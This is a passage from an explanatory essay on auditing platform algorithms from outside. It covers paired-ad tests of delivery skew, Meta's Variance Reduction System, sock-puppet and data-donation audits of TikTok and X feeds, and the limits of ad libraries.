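A Red voter who misses a reminder loses the same thing whether the operator wanted Blue to win or only wanted the highest turnout. This is the main argument for regulating effects without trying to establish the objective. A regulator that had to prove intent would also depend on documents that a careful operator could avoid writing. Measuring effects looks more practical, though it requires access to the platforms. Tech Policy Press' *Experiments are the best kind of transparency* argues that regulators need regular evidence of how design choices affect a standard set of outcomes, and that only experiments on the platforms themselves can properly provide it. Researchers can pay people to use mock social media apps, but these people may not behave as they do on real ones.

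Legislators can also ban a particular practice, whatever the reason for it. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, for example, prohibits the largest platforms from favouring their own products in rankings. But Franck and Peitz point out that a platform can produce similar effects without doing this. It could give the top place to an outside seller that pays a high commission, and customers might be no better off. A rule that prohibited the effects themselves would cover both cases.

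Measured effects describe only the situations in which someone measured them, whereas an objective helps predict what the system will do in others. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) argues that reward functions in general summarise an agent's preferences compactly and remain useful when the setting changes slightly. In the two-probe example, if the ratio is between 2 and 5, the auditor can predict that message 1 will lose to a message with chances of 0.09 and 0.02, even though nobody has tested that pair, because the other message wins at any ratio above 1.

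Such predictions can fail when actions come to have different consequences. Skalse and colleagues proved that a reward function inferred before such a change may be almost useless for predicting what the system will do afterward. Their proof covers rewards that depend on what happens after each choice, as rewards in business often do. Suppose a chatbot can recommend either a payday loan or a credit union, and the operator's reward for a credit union recommendation is 6 points. The reward for a payday loan recommendation depends on whether the borrower repays on time or rolls the loan over, which means extending it for another fee.

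| | Points if the borrower repays | Points if the loan rolls over | Average if 50% roll over | Average if 90% roll over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Reward 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 9 |

While half of the loans roll over, a payday loan is worth 5 points on average under either reward, so the chatbot recommends the credit union and passes the audit. If a recession raises that share to 90%, a chatbot with reward 1 will keep recommending the credit union, but one with reward 2 will switch to payday loans once it predicts the higher rollover rate. No test under the earlier conditions could have distinguished the two, but an auditor who had considered both rewards could have looked for the difference by giving the chatbot simulated users who were very unlikely to repay on time.

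## Testing advertising delivery from outside

Researchers without inside access to an advertising platform test it for delivery skew by buying ads. Anyone can buy an ad for a few dollars, choose who is eligible to see it, and read the platform's report on who saw it.

### Buying two ads

Suppose an auditor suspects that a platform shows ads for supermarket cashiers mostly to women. She could run one such ad and count the women who saw it, but a result of 60% would tell her little. More women than men may have been online that day, or other advertisers may have been bidding heavily for men. In a paired-ad audit, she therefore buys a second ad, perhaps for taxi drivers, and compares the two:

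1. She gives both ads the same audience, budget and objective.
2. She starts them at the same time, so that they face the same people and the same rival advertisers.
3. She varies one feature, such as the job on offer or only the photo.
4. She looks up the share of women among the people each ad reached.
5. She checks whether the shares differ by more than chance would explain, then repeats the test on a fresh audience.

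The usual check is

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √(s × (1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

where s₁ and s₂ are the two shares of women, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people reached, and s is the share of women in both groups together. If each ad reaches 1,000 people, of whom 60% and 50% are women, Z is about 4.5. Chance alone would push it beyond 1.96 in either direction only one time in 20. If each ad reaches 100 people, the same shares give a Z of 1.4, which could easily be luck.

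### Finding out who saw them

Facebook's reports to advertisers break viewers down by age, gender and location, but not by race. Ali and colleagues inferred race using North Carolina's voter records, which list each voter's name, address and race. They uploaded a list of white voters from one set of regions and Black voters from another, so a viewer in Charlotte, for example, was probably Black. They repeated the test for housing ads with the regions swapped, in case people in different cities wanted different homes. About 10% of the views came from outside the chosen regions, probably because people had moved or were travelling, and the researchers could not infer those viewers' race.

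*Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2021) used counties in the same way to infer viewers' gender on LinkedIn. LinkedIn hides a viewer's county if two or fewer people there saw the ad, which left 31% to 43% of viewers unclassified. This has little effect on the results if the unclassified viewers have the same mix of men and women as the rest, but an outside auditor has to assume that they do.

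An auditor can also guess race from a person's surname and address. Suppose the guesses are right 80% of the time for both Black and white viewers. If one ad's audience is 70% Black and another's is 50% Black, the auditor would measure 62% and 50%, so a gap of 20 points would look like 12. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) shows that such errors can hide real skew, especially when the auditor accepts any guess with a probability of at least 50%. An auditor who knows the error rate can correct for it, in this example by dividing the measured gap by 0.6.

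### Lumberjacks, cashiers and white squares

Ali and colleagues ran Facebook ads for eleven kinds of job in 2019, all with the same target audience and budget. The people who saw the ads for lumber jobs were 90% male and 72% white. Those who saw the ads for supermarket cashiers were 85% female, and those who saw the ads for taxi drivers were 75% Black.

Researchers compared an ad about bodybuilding with one about cosmetics to find out which part of an ad affected who saw it. The photo had by far the largest effect. When they swapped the photos about six and a half hours into the run, the gender makeup of the two audiences reversed within an hour, although men's and women's click rates had not changed significantly.

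The researchers then made photos 98% transparent, so people saw a white square but the file still contained the original image data. Among all US users, ads with invisible photos chosen to appeal to men reached audiences that were about 58% men, compared with 44% for those chosen to appeal to women. Since viewers could not tell the white squares apart, Facebook's software must have classified the photos and predicted who would be interested.

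### The price of reaching opponents

In the sequel, *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2021), Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues tested political ads. They copied ads from the campaigns of Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders and aimed them at roughly equal numbers of registered Democrats and Republicans. The Sanders ad's audience was almost 70% Democratic, and the Trump ad's was just under 40%. An earlier version of the paper, *Ad Delivery Algorithms* (2019), reports that the audience for neutral ads was 47% Democratic.

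In another test, the researchers asked Facebook to reach as many different people as possible, regardless of clicks. Each ad had a budget of $100 a day for a week. In an audience that Facebook considered conservative, the Trump ad reached 21,792 people and the Sanders ad reached 17,964. In a liberal audience, the Sanders ad cost $21 per thousand people reached, while the Trump ad cost more than $40. A campaign trying to persuade the other side therefore reached fewer people for the same money than a rival advertising to its own supporters.

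Viewers' reactions could explain part of this, so the researchers also ran identical ads that encouraged people to register to vote. The link took anyone who clicked to a government website, but sent Facebook's link-checking software to a page for Trump or Sanders. Reaching the audience on the opposite political side from that page still cost 1.4 times as much as reaching the audience on the same side.

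The skew disappeared when the researchers built the audience from lists of political donors instead of voters, perhaps because Facebook knew too little about the donors. The researchers also caution that their ads may not represent political ads in general. But the skew they found with voter lists suggests that a campaign whose ads reached only its supporters may have tried to reach everyone else and been held back by the platform's prices.

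### Are the viewers better qualified?

If a platform shows a lumberjack job ad to more men than women, it could defend the skew by arguing that more men are qualified for the job. US law lets employers prefer people with qualifications the job requires, so this argument might also be a legal defence.

Imana and colleagues controlled for qualifications by pairing ads for jobs that require the same skills but employ different shares of women. Delivering pizza for Domino's takes much the same skills as delivering groceries for Instacart, yet 98% of Domino's drivers were men, while more than half of Instacart's were women. The researchers also paired software jobs at Nvidia and Netflix, and sales jobs at a car dealer and a jeweller. If a platform delivered ads based only on qualifications, both ads in a pair should reach about the same share of women.

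On Facebook, the two ads reached significantly different shares of women in all nine tests, three for each pair of jobs. More men saw the Domino's ad, and more women saw the Instacart ad. On LinkedIn, only one of the nine tests crossed the significance threshold, and it barely did. With nine tests, there is a 37% chance that at least one will cross it by luck.

The advertiser's objective could also have explained the skew. In these tests, the researchers had asked Facebook to show the ad to people likely to act on it, as an employer probably would. When they asked it to reach as many people as possible instead, the gaps shrank, but seven of nine were still significant. The employer's choice of objective may therefore make the skew worse, but the platform produces some of it anyway.

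People qualified for the same job can still differ in whether they want it. If more women than men would like to work for Instacart, a system that predicts interest will show women more of Instacart's job ads, and an auditor using this design cannot tell whether the prediction is right.

### Three causes of skew

Corpus and Koenecke describe three main causes of skewed delivery. The transparent photos isolated one of them, predicted relevance, which is the platform's estimate of who will respond to an ad. This estimate may be accurate or may reflect a stereotype.

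Competition from other advertisers also skews delivery. If they bid more to reach women, an ad with a small budget will lose more of those auctions and reach mostly men. Ali and colleagues tested this by running one ad with daily budgets from $1 to $50. With the smallest budgets, its audience was more than 55% men, and with the largest, fewer than 45%. An employer could therefore make its ad's audience more male just by spending less.

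Groups can also differ in their base rate of engagement, or how often they actually respond. Suppose 3% of women and 2% of men would click on the cashier ad, and showing it costs the same for both. A system that maximises clicks would spend the whole budget on women, because each dollar spent on them buys 50% more clicks. A difference of one percentage point in click rates could produce an all-female audience, at least until the platform ran out of women to show the ad to or the price of reaching them rose. Better predictions would not fix this, and an even split would mean fewer clicks.

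A paired audit largely removes competition as an explanation, since both ads face the same rivals. Separating a stereotype from an accurate prediction is much harder for an outsider. She could compare the click rates of the men and women who saw the ad, but the platform picked those people because it expected them to click, so they may not resemble the people it didn't choose.

As with the town's election reminders, skew alone does not show that anyone aimed to discriminate, because a system that only maximises clicks can produce the same skew. Ali and colleagues argue that skewed delivery of job and housing ads may be unlawful even if the advertiser did nothing wrong. They do not treat skew as wrong in itself, and few people would object if a cosmetics ad reached mostly women.

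### Showing the algorithm one ad and people another

Companies that compare two ads to see which works better face a similar problem. If the new ad gets more clicks, people may like it more, or the platform may have shown it to people who were already more likely to click.

Pal and Susarla (2026), in *Algorithm or Creative?*, propose adding a hybrid that gives the algorithm the new ad's data but shows people the old ad. They tried this on Meta with a new ad that included the line "Women applicants encouraged". In the hybrid, only the delivery algorithm could read that line.

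| Version | What the algorithm received | What people saw | Women's share of views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ad | Old data | Old ad | 34.5% |
| Hybrid | New data | Old ad | 36.6% |
| New ad | New data | New ad | 35.9% |

People saw the same thing in the old ad and the hybrid, so the rise of 2.07 percentage points from the old ad to the hybrid estimates the algorithm's response to the new data. The fall of 0.68 points from the hybrid to the new ad estimates the effect of what people saw. An ordinary test would compare only the old and new ads and find a rise of 1.39 points. Pal and Susarla conclude that about three-quarters of the total movement, up and down, came from the algorithm.

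The data are too weak to support that conclusion. The estimate of 2.07 points has a standard error of 1.84, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −1.5 to 5.7. None of the three differences was statistically significant, but this is not in the paper's abstract. The design did recover the right answer in a simulated auction where the researchers knew the true effects.

The method also works only if the algorithm treats the hybrid like the new ad. This becomes less likely as the test runs, because the algorithm learns from people's reactions, and people see the new wording only in the new ad. The fall of 0.68 points may reflect this learning.

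Each version had more than 33,000 views, but views on the same day are not independent, because they all depend on what the algorithm has learned so far. The usual formula for Z assumes they are independent, and Pal and Susarla found that the real uncertainty was about five times what that assumption gives. If the cashier example had the same problem, its Z of 4.5 would fall to 0.9, and the skew could be luck. Imana and colleagues' Facebook results for sales jobs, with Z-scores of at least 11, would remain statistically significant even after this correction. Repeating a test on several audiences, as they did, is also a good safeguard.

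### A state agency splits its budget

The state agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study wanted equal numbers of men and women to see its Google ads for small business owners. It had been running two campaigns with the same ads. It set one to maximise clicks, and over 31 weeks 55.0% of that campaign's views came from men, counting only users whom Google had labelled male or female. It set the other to maximise conversions, meaning further clicks on useful parts of the website, and that campaign showed no consistent gender skew.

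Men clicked on the ads more often than women in the first campaign, so different base rates may explain the skew, but the researchers could not confirm this from outside Google.

Their remedy was to split the budget. The simplest version replaces the single campaign with one for men and one for women, each with half the money. This excludes unlabelled users, whose gender Google has not inferred. Earlier research suggests they are more likely to be poor or non-binary. Google does not let advertisers target them separately, so the researchers alternated between including them in the men's campaign and including them in the women's. The table shows the results for the campaign that maximised clicks.

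| Who could see the ads | Men's share of spending | Men's share of views |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, in one campaign | 56.3% | 55.0% |
| Men or women only | 49.9% | 52.2% |
| Men or women, plus unlabelled users | 53.2% | 54.7% |

When the agency ran separate campaigns for men and women, it spent almost equally on both, but men still got more of the views because women cost more to reach. Based on the figures, a view by a woman cost roughly 10% more than a view by a man. To get equal views, an agency would have to spend more on women and keep adjusting the split as prices changed.

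Adding unlabelled users made the campaigns cheaper and narrowed the price gap between men and women, but it barely changed who saw the ads. The drop from 55.0% to 54.7% is well within the margin of error. At the original campaign's scale, that drop would mean about 400 more women, compared with over 4,000 for the split that left unlabelled users out. Corpus and Koenecke describe their design as a middle ground between cost and skew. That is fair for the cost, but the evidence that the design reduced skew in views is weak. The split also ran for only six weeks, in January and February, while the original campaign ran from April to November, so seasonal changes could have affected the comparison.

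### Meta's built-in correction

Advertisers in the United States cannot use this remedy for housing, job or credit ads, because platforms do not let them target those ads by gender. In 2022 Meta settled a US Department of Justice case over discriminatory advertising and agreed to correct its delivery of housing ads. It built the Variance Reduction System (VRS) to do this, and voluntarily extended it to job and credit ads.

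Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, explain how it works. For each ad, Meta calculates

variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − delivered share|

The sum runs over the groups, such as men and women. A group's eligible share is its share of all ad views by the eligible audience in the previous 30 days, and its delivered share is its share of this ad's views. If men and women each have an eligible share of 50% but women get 60% of this ad's views, the variance is 10%, because a tenth of the views would have to go to men instead of women for the delivered shares to match the eligible shares.

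As the ad runs, VRS measures the variance and raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular viewers to reduce it. The part that adjusts bids does not receive any individual's race or gender. To measure variance by race, Meta estimates race from surnames and postcodes and accepts any estimate with at least a 50% probability of being correct, the threshold at which errors are most likely to hide skew. The settlement requires variance by race to be below 10% for 81% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views.

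Advertisers switch VRS on when they declare that an ad is for housing. The researchers therefore took ads for other things, such as golf, a hair product and a university, and ran each one twice, once normally and once declared as housing. They ran 36 of these pairs, measuring race in 18 and gender in the other 18. The variance by race was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it in all 18 pairs. The variance by gender was smaller to begin with, and was below 5% without VRS in 15 of the 18 pairs.

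These figures are partly circular. The researchers could not see the eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the ads that ran with VRS, which makes those ads look close to the target. But an independent check supports their estimate of 42% Black. They had uploaded equal numbers of Black and white voters, and about 43% of the people Meta matched to accounts were Black.

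Under VRS, the same budget also reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and the cost per person rose by 12%. The hair product ad would normally have reached mostly Black women, but in four of its six pairs, both of the groups compared (Black and white people, or men and women) saw less of it under VRS. The settlement permits this because it sets no minimum for how many people an ad must reach. It also counts views instead of people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times counts as having no variance by gender.

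Because the target is a percentage of ads, Meta could also meet it while leaving the largest campaigns uncorrected. In a sample of political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of views. Imana and colleagues have no evidence that Meta does this, but Guidehouse, the settlement's official reviewer, would have trouble ruling it out because it works from totals that Meta supplies and does not run test ads.

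In the vast majority of cases they tested, dividing $20 equally between Black men, Black women, white men and white women reached more people in each group than VRS did with the same money. Meta could split budgets this way for advertisers, using the estimates of race it already makes. Corpus and Koenecke's results suggest this would still cost more than an ordinary campaign.

The researchers also declared the hair product ad as a job ad and as a credit ad. When they declared it as a housing ad, 43% to 44% of its views came from Black users, compared with 60% to 65% without VRS. Under the job and credit labels, the figure was 55% to 60%, and the variance stayed above 10%. Meta had said it used the same system for all three kinds of ad, but the company had a legal target only for housing.

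## Testing social media feeds from outside

Advertisers can look up who saw their ads, but social media companies give outsiders no such report for ordinary posts. To find out who is shown which posts, auditors have to collect the feeds themselves, which they can do in three main ways.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test accounts | How a feed responds to behaviour the auditor chooses | The accounts may not behave like people |
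| Data donated by real users | What actual people see | Their own choices helped to shape their feeds |
| Random assignment of real users to different feeds | How a feed changes what people see, think and do | Outsiders can usually compare only the feeds a platform offers |

### Accounts run by software

Test accounts, also called sock puppets, are profiles that researchers control. Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLike*, built a program that learns how to steer a TikTok account toward a chosen kind of video, such as sad videos about mental health. Software gives each video two scores from 0 to 1, one for how well it fits the topic (t) and one for how negative it is (s). The program then earns

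reward = 1 − √((1 − t)² + (1 − s)²) ÷ √2

A very sad video about mental health scores 1, and a cheerful cat video scores 0. The program learns by trial and error which actions, such as liking or skipping, bring more high-scoring videos. It got TikTok to serve twice as much negative mental health content as in a control run.

This result supports the claim that an account behaving this way gets a much darker feed. It does not show how many real users behave this way. It also provides little evidence about TikTok's aims, because any system that gives people more of what they like would respond similarly.

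Other researchers give their accounts fixed interests and watch how the feed develops. Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, ran 68 accounts through US servers. A language model used each video's description and transcript to determine whether the account should watch and like it or skip it. In one test, 32 accounts each watched 25 videos on a single divisive topic, then browsed TikTok's main feed for up to an hour a day over 15 days. They also liked any cooking videos that appeared.

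The eight accounts interested in US politics received 5,117 videos on that topic. Accounts interested in the flat-earth theory received 735 on theirs, those interested in vaccines 126, and those interested in climate change only 6, as cooking videos took over those feeds. Popularity does not fully explain the difference, since hashtags about vaccines and US politics were about equally common. TikTok may have a rule that demotes topics prone to misinformation, which would be part of its configured objective, but researchers could not observe such a rule directly through the accounts.

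In January 2026 the researchers ran four more accounts that liked videos both for and against right-wing politics. TikTok mostly showed them videos against it, and the imbalance grew slightly over nine days. Earlier audits had found TikTok pushing users toward right-leaning videos. Pecher and colleagues suggest that events in the United States may explain the change. Nine days of data from four accounts is weak evidence of any lasting preference.

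A test account also has to signal an interest strongly enough for the platform to detect it. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) found that passively watching partisan videos was not enough to make TikTok's recommendations meaningfully political. An auditor who did nothing more than watch could have wrongly concluded that TikTok does not personalise political content.

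On X, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 accounts for 24 days from Election Day in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas with different politics and backgrounds, and a language model decided how each persona would react to each post. The accounts browsed both of X's feeds: "For You", which an algorithm ranks, and "Following", which shows posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first. For each kind of post, the researchers calculated

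amplification = (share of For You posts ÷ share of Following posts − 1) × 100%

If 12% of the posts in For You are right-leaning, compared with 10% in Following, the amplification is 20%. Morosini and colleagues found that X amplified right-leaning posts for left-leaning and right-leaning personas alike. It did not significantly amplify left-leaning posts overall, and For You showed right-leaning personas fewer of them than Following did.

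Two things complicate the comparison. The accounts chose whom to follow from X's suggestions, so any slant in those suggestions would also affect the Following feed. For You also draws from a larger pool of posts. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (Ye, Luceri and Ferrara, 2024) puts the share of posts from accounts the user does not follow at about half. The amplification figure therefore combines the effects of the larger pool and the ranking.

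The design allowed Morosini and colleagues to run a test that would be almost impossible with real people. They gave copies of the same persona a different apparent age, gender or location while keeping their behavioural instructions identical. Averaged over all personas, these changes made little difference to the feeds. For individual personas, significant differences were about twice as common as expected by chance, and they went in both directions.

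### Feeds from real people

Real users can donate their data by installing a browser extension that records their feeds. Auditors then don't have to invent realistic behaviour, but they have more trouble isolating the algorithm's contribution. A user's feed may be full of conservative posts simply because she follows conservative accounts. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), which analyses accounts' visibility on Twitter, is explicitly a description of what users experienced and not a strict causal test of the algorithm.

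Auditors can compare a person's algorithmic feed with their chronological feed by recording both. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, paid X users in the United States to run an extension that saved the first 100 posts in each feed. The first round, in July 2023, had 784 participants.

Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feeds and 14.6% of the chronological ones. For liberal posts the shares were 33.0% and 32.0%. The chronological feeds already leaned left, as did many of the participants, but the algorithm increased the share of conservative posts more than the share of liberal ones. An auditor who collected only the algorithmic feeds would have found almost twice as many liberal posts as conservative ones, and might have concluded that X favoured the left.

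Other differences between the two feeds were larger. After adjusting for differences between users, posts from news organisations appeared 58% less often in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and posts from political activists 27% more often. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many likes on average. This fits a system that maximises engagement, but the algorithm itself creates some of the difference, because posts it shows to more people collect more likes. The chronological feed also puts the newest posts first, which have had less time to collect likes.

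### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The recordings were part of a larger experiment on whether the algorithm changes people's opinions. Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned active US users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. They could do this without X's cooperation because any user could choose either feed. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

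Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% used the chronological one. The researchers compared people who switched feeds with people who stayed on the same one, separately for the roughly 1,200 who started on the chronological feed and the 3,759 who started on the algorithmic feed.

The table gives the effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

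| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Trump was unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01, not significant |
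| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02, not significant |
| Partisanship and hostility between parties | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

About 25% of the people who switched the algorithm on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with about 20% of those who left it off, an estimated difference of 5.5 percentage points (interval 0.8 to 10.2). Switching the algorithm on also made people 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively (1.8 to 13.0) and 4.7 points more likely to share Republican policy priorities (0.7 to 8.7).

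This is good evidence of an effect, although the intervals are wide enough that the true effects could be very small. The changes seem to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, but the sample was too small to test this reliably. Compliance was also self-reported for most participants, and about 85% said they had stayed on their assigned feed always or most of the time.

Switching the algorithm off had no detectable political effect, even though that comparison included three times as many people. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the algorithm changing whom people follow. They collected lists of followed accounts from 2,387 participants. Those who switched the algorithm on became more likely to follow conservative political activists, by 0.18 standard deviations (0.05 to 0.32), but no more likely to follow liberal accounts. Switching it off did not significantly change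 the kinds of accounts people followed.

A person who follows an activist because of the algorithm will keep seeing that activist's posts in the chronological feed. Among the small group who ran the extension again at the end, those who had switched the algorithm on had 9.0 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than those who had not (2.6 to 15.5). If this explanation is right, most of the people who switched the algorithm off had already been through the change it causes.

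The asymmetry may also have arisen because the two groups were different kinds of people. Users had to choose the chronological feed themselves, and those who did were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such traits did not remove the asymmetry, but people who want more control over their feeds may also react differently to what they see. Random assignment makes the comparison within each group fair but doesn't remove differences between the groups.

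### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election

The largest earlier experiment tested only the switch from an algorithmic feed to a chronological one. For *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to move some Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton SPIA (2023). Those who were moved spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

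Gauthier and colleagues' results do not contradict this, since they too found no change in attitudes after switching an algorithm off. If their explanation also holds for Facebook, the 2020 experiment came too late to detect the algorithm's effect on people who had already used it for years. Nobody has shown that it does, and X and Facebook differ in users and content.

Small effects may also matter over time. The Integrity Institute's *How Much Has Social Media Affected Polarization?* argues that the 2020 experiments were too small to test whether social media has contributed substantially to polarisation in the United States. In those experiments, the estimated effect of about six weeks of changed ranking was less than 0.03 standard deviations, compared with a nationwide rise of 1.1. If an effect of 0.03 were added every six weeks, the total would reach 1.1 in under five years. It is unknown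 whether the effects do add up, and the institute sees other reasons to doubt that social media caused the rise.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) makes a more specific criticism of the feed that Guess and colleagues used for comparison. Meta made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's algorithm around the election, partly to make untrustworthy news less visible. Using a separate Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views fell by about 24% during a period that overlapped with the experiment.

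Guess and colleagues had reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. If 10% of the chronological feed was untrustworthy, the share in the algorithmic feed would be 5.9%. If the emergency changes had reduced the algorithmic feed's share by 24%, Facebook's usual algorithm would have shown about 7.8%, and the gap would have been 22% instead of 41%. This is only a rough guide, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and studied periods that only partly overlapped.

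Meta told the editor of *Science*, which published the experiment, that it had been forthcoming about the emergency measures, Courthouse News reported in *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely. Guess and colleagues replied that their results applied to the algorithm in use at the time and that their conclusions stood.

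That reply is partly fair, because Bagchi and colleagues did not show that attitudes would have changed under the usual algorithm. But the experiment cannot establish what Facebook's algorithm does in ordinary times, and readers had little way of knowing how unusual the comparison was. According to Iyer (2023), in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, Wagner had earlier called the research rigorous but said that Meta "set the agenda" in ways that limited the researchers' independence.

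Researchers can sometimes change a feed without the platform's help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to move hostile partisan posts up or down in people's X feeds. According to Graham's summary, showing fewer of these posts shifted people's feelings toward their political opponents by more than two points on a 100-point scale. The experiment shows that ranking can affect hostility between parties, but it doesn't show what X optimises for, because the researchers chose the ranking.

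### Elon Musk's posts in July 2024

The clearest outside claim that X's owner biased the platform relies on public engagement counts. Graham and Andrejevic (2024) compared Elon Musk's posts with those of other prominent political accounts from January to October 2024. A statistical test for sudden changes found one around 13 July, the day someone tried to assassinate Trump and Musk endorsed him.

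| Change after mid-July 2024 | Musk | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |

Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that Musk's posts gained about 6.4 million more views than the other accounts' posts did. Part of this difference comes from Musk's larger starting audience. His posts already averaged 4.43 million more views than the others, so a 57% rise for everyone would have increased his lead by about 2.5 million, leaving nearly 4 million views unexplained.

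X may have boosted Musk's posts, but the news could also have drawn people to them. Musk had just endorsed a candidate who had survived a shooting, and the comparison accounts had not become part of the story in the same way. By these figures, likes per view rose by about 20% for Musk and 46% for the comparison accounts. X could have caused that difference by showing his posts to people who cared less about them, but an influx of curious readers could also have caused it.

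Graham and Andrejevic also compared Republican and Democratic accounts. The Republican accounts gained more views after mid-July, but the two groups did not differ significantly in retweets. X had restricted access to its data, so the researchers could not be sure they had collected every post. They also acknowledge that they cannot tell whether anyone changed the algorithm. Their evidence supports the claim that reach rose unusually, but it only weakly supports a claim about what X set the algorithm to optimize.

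Morosini and colleagues' later test does not settle the matter. It began in November 2024, so it has no earlier data for comparison, and it measured the political slant of feeds rather than the reach of Musk's posts.

### Engagement or the owner's politics

Several of these studies found that X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. That slant could come from training on engagement, as Wiedemann argued, or the owner, Elon Musk, could have tilted the feed deliberately. Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, before Musk bought the company. Musk therefore cannot have started the slant, though he could have added to it.

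An auditor can try to separate the explanations by comparing posts that draw equal reactions. Suppose a left-wing post and a right-wing post each appear in the chronological feeds of 1,000 similar people, and each gets 30 likes. If the algorithm then shows the right-wing post to three times as many people as the left-wing one, likes alone do not explain the difference. The auditor would need to repeat this with many pairs and consider reactions she cannot see, such as how long people spend reading each post.

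Another test is to find a country or period where left-wing posts get more reactions than right-wing ones. A system that maximises engagement should favour the left there, while one that gives right-wing posts a fixed bonus would favour the left less or not at all. TikTok's apparent move from right-leaning to anti-right videos is the kind of reversal an auditor would look for, although changes to the algorithm could also explain it.

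The timing of a change can also be evidence. If researchers had run the same test accounts since spring 2024 without changing their behaviour, they could have checked whether X began showing those accounts Musk's posts more often in July. A sudden increase for him but not for equally popular authors would suggest a rule about his account. X's own records of the scores and weights used to select each post would be stronger evidence.

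Even proof that Musk's posts received a bonus would not establish intent, but there is some evidence of intent in an earlier episode. Graham and Andrejevic recount that in 2023, after a Super Bowl post by President Joe Biden outperformed one of Musk's, Musk reportedly had about 80 engineers boost his posts. He then posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" force-feeding a bottle to another labelled "Twitter".

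## What ad libraries, published code and legal powers disclose

The story of Musk's 80 engineers came from people inside Twitter. Measuring feeds could not have shown why his posts suddenly spread. Without informants, outsiders depend on what a company publishes or what the law makes it hand over. An ad library can show whom an advertiser asked to reach without showing whom the platform picked. Published code can show how a feed scores posts, but not why the company wanted them scored that way.

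### Ad libraries and ad notices

An ad library is a public, searchable archive of the ads that have run on a platform. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires one from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to PPC Land's (2026) summary of Article 39, each entry must give the ad's content, advertiser, dates, targeting parameters and reach, and must stay available for a year after the ad last ran.

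The entry for the supermarket that advertised a cashier's job to every adult in a city would show the ad, the supermarket's name and "adults in this city" as the target. Anyone could also look up whether the supermarket was advertising a manager's job to a different audience. But the entry would not show which adults the platform expected to click, or which ads the cashier ad competed against. Meta's library breaks down an ad's EU reach by age and gender, so it would show a skew toward women but not its cause.

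A library can therefore expose targeting better than delivery. If the operator who favoured Blue had bought ads and selected Blue voters as the audience, the library would have shown that selection. If he had selected all voters but written the ad so that the platform's predictions would direct it to Blue voters, the library would have listed the audience as "all voters". Libraries also omit text messages and chatbot replies, and a platform can make its library's search results look cleaner, as Reuters reported Meta did.

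Notices with titles such as "Why am I seeing this ad?" give similar information to one recipient at a time. Article 26 of the DSA requires platforms to identify each ad's advertiser and the main parameters used to choose the recipient. An accurate notice can still omit the parameter that matters. *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (Andreou et al., 2018) found that Facebook's notices gave at most one of the attributes an advertiser had selected, apparently the most common one. An advertiser could therefore hide a sensitive attribute by adding a very common one, such as using a mobile phone, and the notice would mention only the phone. Facebook has since expanded its notices, but even a complete one would give Dana no information about the ads she did not get.

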